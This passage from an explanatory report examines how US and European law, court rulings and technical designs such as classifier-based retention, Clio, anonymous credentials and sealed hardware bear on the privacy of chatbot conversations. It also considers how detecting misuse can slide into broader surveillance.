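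There is much less evidence that these decisions increased the monitoring of individuals. Officials learned which organisations were using GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic promised to tell them about malicious activity. The access logs in the secret framework reportedly cover people who handle a model before its release, not the public. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reviews flagged users' other conversations, but it presents these reviews as part of its own safeguards. Police requests for ChatGPT data were already growing quickly before June.

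The published order and the quoted parts of Lutnick's letters don't require companies to give the government ordinary users' names or prompts. The framework could contain such a requirement, but nobody who has described it to reporters has mentioned one.

The nationality rule came closest to requiring identity checks on the general public, and it failed partly because Anthropic couldn't tell who its users were. AI companies are now building better identity checks for their own reasons. If a future government issued a similar order, a company might be able to obey it without shutting anything down, and far fewer Americans would notice.

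## Can misuse be detected without exposing everyone's conversations?

As AI companies get better at identifying their users, privacy depends more on what officials may demand from those companies. The main constitutional limit in the United States is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The police usually need a warrant for a search, and a judge grants one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. But if obtaining a record doesn't legally count as a search, the Constitution doesn't require a warrant.

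### From bank records to chat logs

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Taken literally, it would remove constitutional protection from anything people type into a chatbot.

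Courts have since narrowed the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails on a provider's servers, so the government needs a warrant to read them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government conducts a search when it obtains seven days of a phone's location records. The Court reasoned that these records reveal far more than cheques do, and that people can hardly avoid creating them because modern life requires a phone.

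In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had used a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to check its records for every phone near the scene. The court held, by six votes to three, that this was a search, even though the police obtained only about two hours of data and users had turned on the tracking themselves. Justice Elena Kagan compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

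A chat log resembles an email much more than a location record does, so this reasoning should help chatbot users. But the ruling was only about location. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that federal courts apparently hadn't yet decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) advises defence lawyers to rely on *Warshak* as well, because it protects the contents of messages. The dissenting justices in the location case would have kept a broader third-party doctrine. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito warned that the police might soon need a warrant even for someone's Amazon purchases.

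These protections also depend on where a person lives. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States, even if an American company stores their conversations.

### Rulings on chatbot records in 2026

Congress can protect records that the Constitution doesn't. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally requires a warrant for the contents of messages that certain online services store. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers both prompts and answers, and notes that a federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI.

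A ruling on 3 December makes this less certain. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI tried to keep the attacker's conversations secret. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered their publication with narrow redactions, and found that OpenAI hadn't shown the Act applies to ChatGPT. Another court could still find that the Act applies. If courts decided otherwise, users would have to rely on the Constitution and company policies, such as OpenAI's policy of requiring a warrant before it discloses content.

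Judges have also disagreed about whether people can keep legal research with a chatbot out of court. In February a federal judge ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude weren't confidential enough for attorney-client privilege. He relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to share data with the authorities, according to Woods Rogers' *Your AI Chatbot Just Became a Federal Witness*. In June a New York state judge blocked a demand for a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit, calling them protected legal research, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Neither ruling decides when the police need a warrant.

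Private lawsuits can expose far more people than a police investigation. In January a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to news organisations and others suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). The users were not suspected of any wrongdoing. Removing their names helps protect their privacy, but people often identify themselves in what they write.

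### A duty to report and a duty to search

Suppose Congress required AI companies to keep conversations suggesting that someone was planning mass murder and report them to a federal office. Supporters could cite *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. De Mello Barreto identifies three reasons for that decision: officials needed legal process to see the banks' own records, the duties covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records clearly helped law enforcement. However, two of the justices who upheld the law warned that significantly extending the reporting duties would raise difficult constitutional questions. Chatbot conversations can also reveal much more than payments do.

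A law that makes companies report the misuse they find is easier to defend than one that makes them search for it. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but it doesn't require them to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a man whom Yahoo and Facebook had reported argued that the companies had searched his accounts on the government's behalf. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because the companies were free not to search. If the government had forced them to, their searches might have counted as government searches.

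| What the law requires | Closest precedent | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report dangerous chats they find | *Rosenow* | Probably lawful |
| Companies keep flagged chats, which officials can get with a warrant | *Shultz* | Possibly lawful if the categories are narrow |
| Companies scan every chat and report matches | *Skinner*, on drug tests for railway workers | Probably a government search, which needs a special justification |
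| Officials can open stored chats whenever they like | *Warshak* and *Chatrie* | Probably unlawful, except in emergencies |

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests under federal rules as government searches, but allowed them without warrants because they served railway safety. The government could similarly argue that scanning chats prevents catastrophes. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the court rejected a hospital programme that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. A scanning programme would therefore be harder to defend if its main purpose was to help the police make arrests.

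If a law only requires companies to report misuse, they can avoid the duty by not looking for it, as de Mello Barreto points out, or by designing their systems so that they can't look.

Human review may also affect whether the police need a warrant. The police may repeat a private company's search without one as long as they learn nothing more than the company did, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment*. Appeals courts disagree about how this applies to reports of abuse images. In some places, the police may need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined, but not one that an employee has already seen. If courts treat chats the same way, having an employee check a chat for false alarms could remove the need for a warrant.

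European privacy law protects personal data whoever holds it, so it has no equivalent of the third-party doctrine. Companies need a stated purpose for collecting data and may not keep it longer than necessary, and people can sue for compensation. In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. In 2016 it ruled that member states couldn't require this either, though in 2020 it allowed temporary exceptions for serious threats to national security. Without such a threat, the court would probably strike down a European law that made AI companies store every chat.

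### Limiting what each person can learn

Technical measures can reduce how much anyone sees in the first place. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask and colleagues, starts from a common problem: someone who needs one fact often has to receive a whole record, which they can then copy or use for something else. Trask and colleagues propose designing systems that provide only the agreed information. They describe five properties such a system may need, which would work roughly like this for a chat scanner:

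- **Input privacy:** software examines a conversation without anyone reading it.
- **Output privacy:** the result reveals only the agreed fact, such as whether the chat matches a category.
- **Input verification:** the recipient can check that the result is based on a genuine conversation.
- **Output verification:** the recipient can check that the agreed software produced the result.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the rules alone, for instance because three organisations each hold part of a key.

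Structured transparency is a way of designing a system, and what the system detects depends on what people choose to look for. A scanner for criticism of the government could have all five properties, so users still have to trust whoever sets the rules.

#### Keeping only flagged conversations

In the simplest design, the company immediately deletes each exchange unless a classifier flags it, and encrypts and stores the flagged ones for a reviewer. If the classifier flags one exchange in a thousand, the company stores 99.9% fewer exchanges than if it kept them all, but a service with a billion exchanges a day would still store a million daily.

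A company that checks each conversation for misuse and then deletes it can catch an open request for help with a nerve agent. It misses a project that someone has split into harmless-looking questions, because it has deleted the earlier ones by the time a pattern appears. Keeping a running risk score for each account would help, but a reviewer couldn't check the score against the deleted questions.

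Users have to trust the company to delete what it promises to, and to control who reads the rest. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a lawsuit in which two users allege that outside contractors review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent. The court hasn't established whether the allegation is true.

#### Looking for patterns across many users

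Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, looks for patterns across many conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see descriptions such as "writing job applications" instead of the conversations. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

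Clio is good at finding coordinated misuse and problems that nobody thought to look for. It helped Anthropic discover a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation looked like a violation. But someone planning an attack alone may never belong to a group large enough to appear in the results. Anthropic also removed the spam accounts, so it can trace a pattern back to individual users when it wants to. Users must trust Anthropic to do this only for serious misuse, and to protect the original conversations.

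#### Proving a fact without giving a name

An anonymous credential can show that someone belongs to a permitted group without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a professional body, checks a person's documents and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When an AI company asks whether the person is a security professional, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential containing that fact. The company can check the proof without learning the person's name. A well-designed system also stops companies from linking their records of the same person, but still lets each company recognise and block someone it has banned.

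Under the US government's June order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, users could have used such a credential to prove they weren't a "foreign person" without giving Anthropic a passport. But it would have excluded anyone without suitable documents, and the system would have taken much longer to build than the few hours Anthropic had.

Credentials detect people who aren't eligible but don't show what eligible people do. An ineligible person may also get access with a borrowed or stolen phone. Privacy is weaker for small groups, because proving that a user is one of 50 specialists in a rare virus nearly identifies them. Users must trust the issuer to check documents properly and the system's designers to prevent tracking. The European Union is introducing digital identity wallets that can reveal one fact at a time, but in 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the planned design would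 let services link a person's separate visits.

#### Deleting everything after the answer

Under zero data retention, the company normally doesn't keep any chats, even flagged ones. Its classifiers catch and miss the same kinds of request as they would if the company stored the chats, but reviewers can't examine flagged chats afterwards, and investigators can't read earlier chats if an attack happens.

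Zero retention offers better protection from later demands than a promise to delete chats after 30 days. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because it had no logs of theirs. Users still have to trust the company's account of what it deletes, since they can't inspect its servers.

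#### Processing chats inside sealed hardware

Some chips can run software in a protected area designed to keep data private even from the machine's owner. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests a signed fingerprint of the software the chip is running. The device compares this with a public list of approved software and sends the encrypted prompt only if they match. The model and a classifier process the prompt inside the protected area, which releases only the answer and perhaps a warning. Apple has used a similar design for its own AI services since 2024 and publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect.

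A classifier running in a protected area of a processor can detect the same misuse as one running elsewhere, and has the same blind spots, but employees can't easily read the conversations or secretly replace the software. Users must still trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the machine. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a data centre's operator has.

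De Mello Barreto notes that a provider could not read conversations if the model ran on users' own devices or computed on encrypted text without decrypting it. Misuse would then mostly have to be detected elsewhere, for example when someone orders DNA.

### Safeguards against function creep

Technical safeguards don't limit what officials may do with the information that gets through. De Mello Barreto suggests a ban on sending unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, oversight boards to review changes in monitoring, and a right to sue over improper access. The table lists these alongside other common safeguards, with the kind of function creep each best prevents.

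| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Officials use reports about weapons to investigate unrelated offences | Legislators can add new purposes |
| Deletion dates | A later government searches old conversations | A court can order a company to keep them |
| Warrants | Police search through many people's chats without suspecting them | Judges can approve broad requests, and emergencies are exempt |
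| Independent audit | A company or agency secretly adds new categories to a scanner | Auditors may not be allowed to see classified orders |
| Published counts | A rare power gradually becomes routine | Totals don't show whether each use was justified |
| A right to sue | Officials or employees break the rules without consequences | People seldom learn that someone has read their chats |

Purpose limits are especially important for data that already exists. Cushing, in *probable cause*, describes a report by the news site 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial records to help choose which drivers the police should stop. A purpose limit works best if courts also reject evidence that officials obtained by breaking it, because otherwise investigators lose little by ignoring the limit.

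A warrant should also limit how much of a conversation the police keep. In a recent fraud case, agents treated whole message threads, including exchanges with the defendant's family, as relevant because of a few messages. Steptoe's *When a Responsive Text Does Not Make the Entire Thread Responsive* (2026) reports that the judge excluded some of these threads from the evidence. The same principle could stop one alarming prompt from exposing months of someone's chats.

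A right to sue probably needs its own law. In a privacy case, OpenAI argues that a user can't sue because she accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A law could stop companies from using their terms to block such lawsuits and require them to notify people once an investigation is over.

### Can a scanner be given a new target?

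Sceptics reply that once a company has built a scanner for one kind of content, a government can order it to look for another. This appears to have happened already. In 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly searched all its customers' incoming emails the year before on behalf of US intelligence. The *New York Times* reported that Yahoo had done this by adapting a system that it used to find spam and child abuse images. According to Reuters, Yahoo's security staff found the program and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the Reuters report misleading.

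Changing what a scanner looks for may be even easier with AI. A traditional scanner for abuse images compares files with a list of known images, so it can't recognise a political opinion. But in October 2025 OpenAI released safety classifiers that follow whatever written policy a developer gives them. Someone could redirect such a classifier from weapons to protests by rewriting a few sentences of the policy.

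Officials can sometimes trigger a company's own search procedures without ordering a search. In *Rosenow*, an FBI agent sent Facebook a subpoena for a man's basic account details and marked the case as involving "child safety", which automatically led Facebook to review his messages and photographs. The agent hadn't known this would happen, but she acknowledged receiving information that she would otherwise have needed a warrant to get. The court still treated the search as Facebook's own choice, although one judge dissented over one of the companies' searches, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Wrestles with Factors*.

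Even without a scanner, officials can use stored chats to choose new targets. In September 2025 federal investigators knew a suspect only by an online username, but he had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had written it. The prompt was unusual enough to make a search for one person reasonable. But Pfefferkorn argues that if OpenAI can find one account this way, it can presumably list everyone who entered a particular prompt.

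This kind of search can spread quickly, as geofence warrants did. Google received its first in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Pfefferkorn notes that they eventually made up over a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States.

The sceptics are therefore right that a scanner's original purpose doesn't limit its later uses. But the geofence case shows that companies can remove a surveillance capability. In July 2025 Google moved users' location histories from its own servers to their devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Similarly, if an AI company deletes every unflagged chat, a government that redirects the company's scanner can search future conversations but not the deleted ones.

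A public list of fingerprints of a scanner's software would make a secret change like Yahoo's harder, because users' devices would not connect to a version that wasn't on the list. The government could still order the company to add a new version, but outside researchers would then have a chance to notice. This works only if the fingerprinted software includes the scanner's written policy. Otherwise, someone could change what the scanner looks for without changing the fingerprint.
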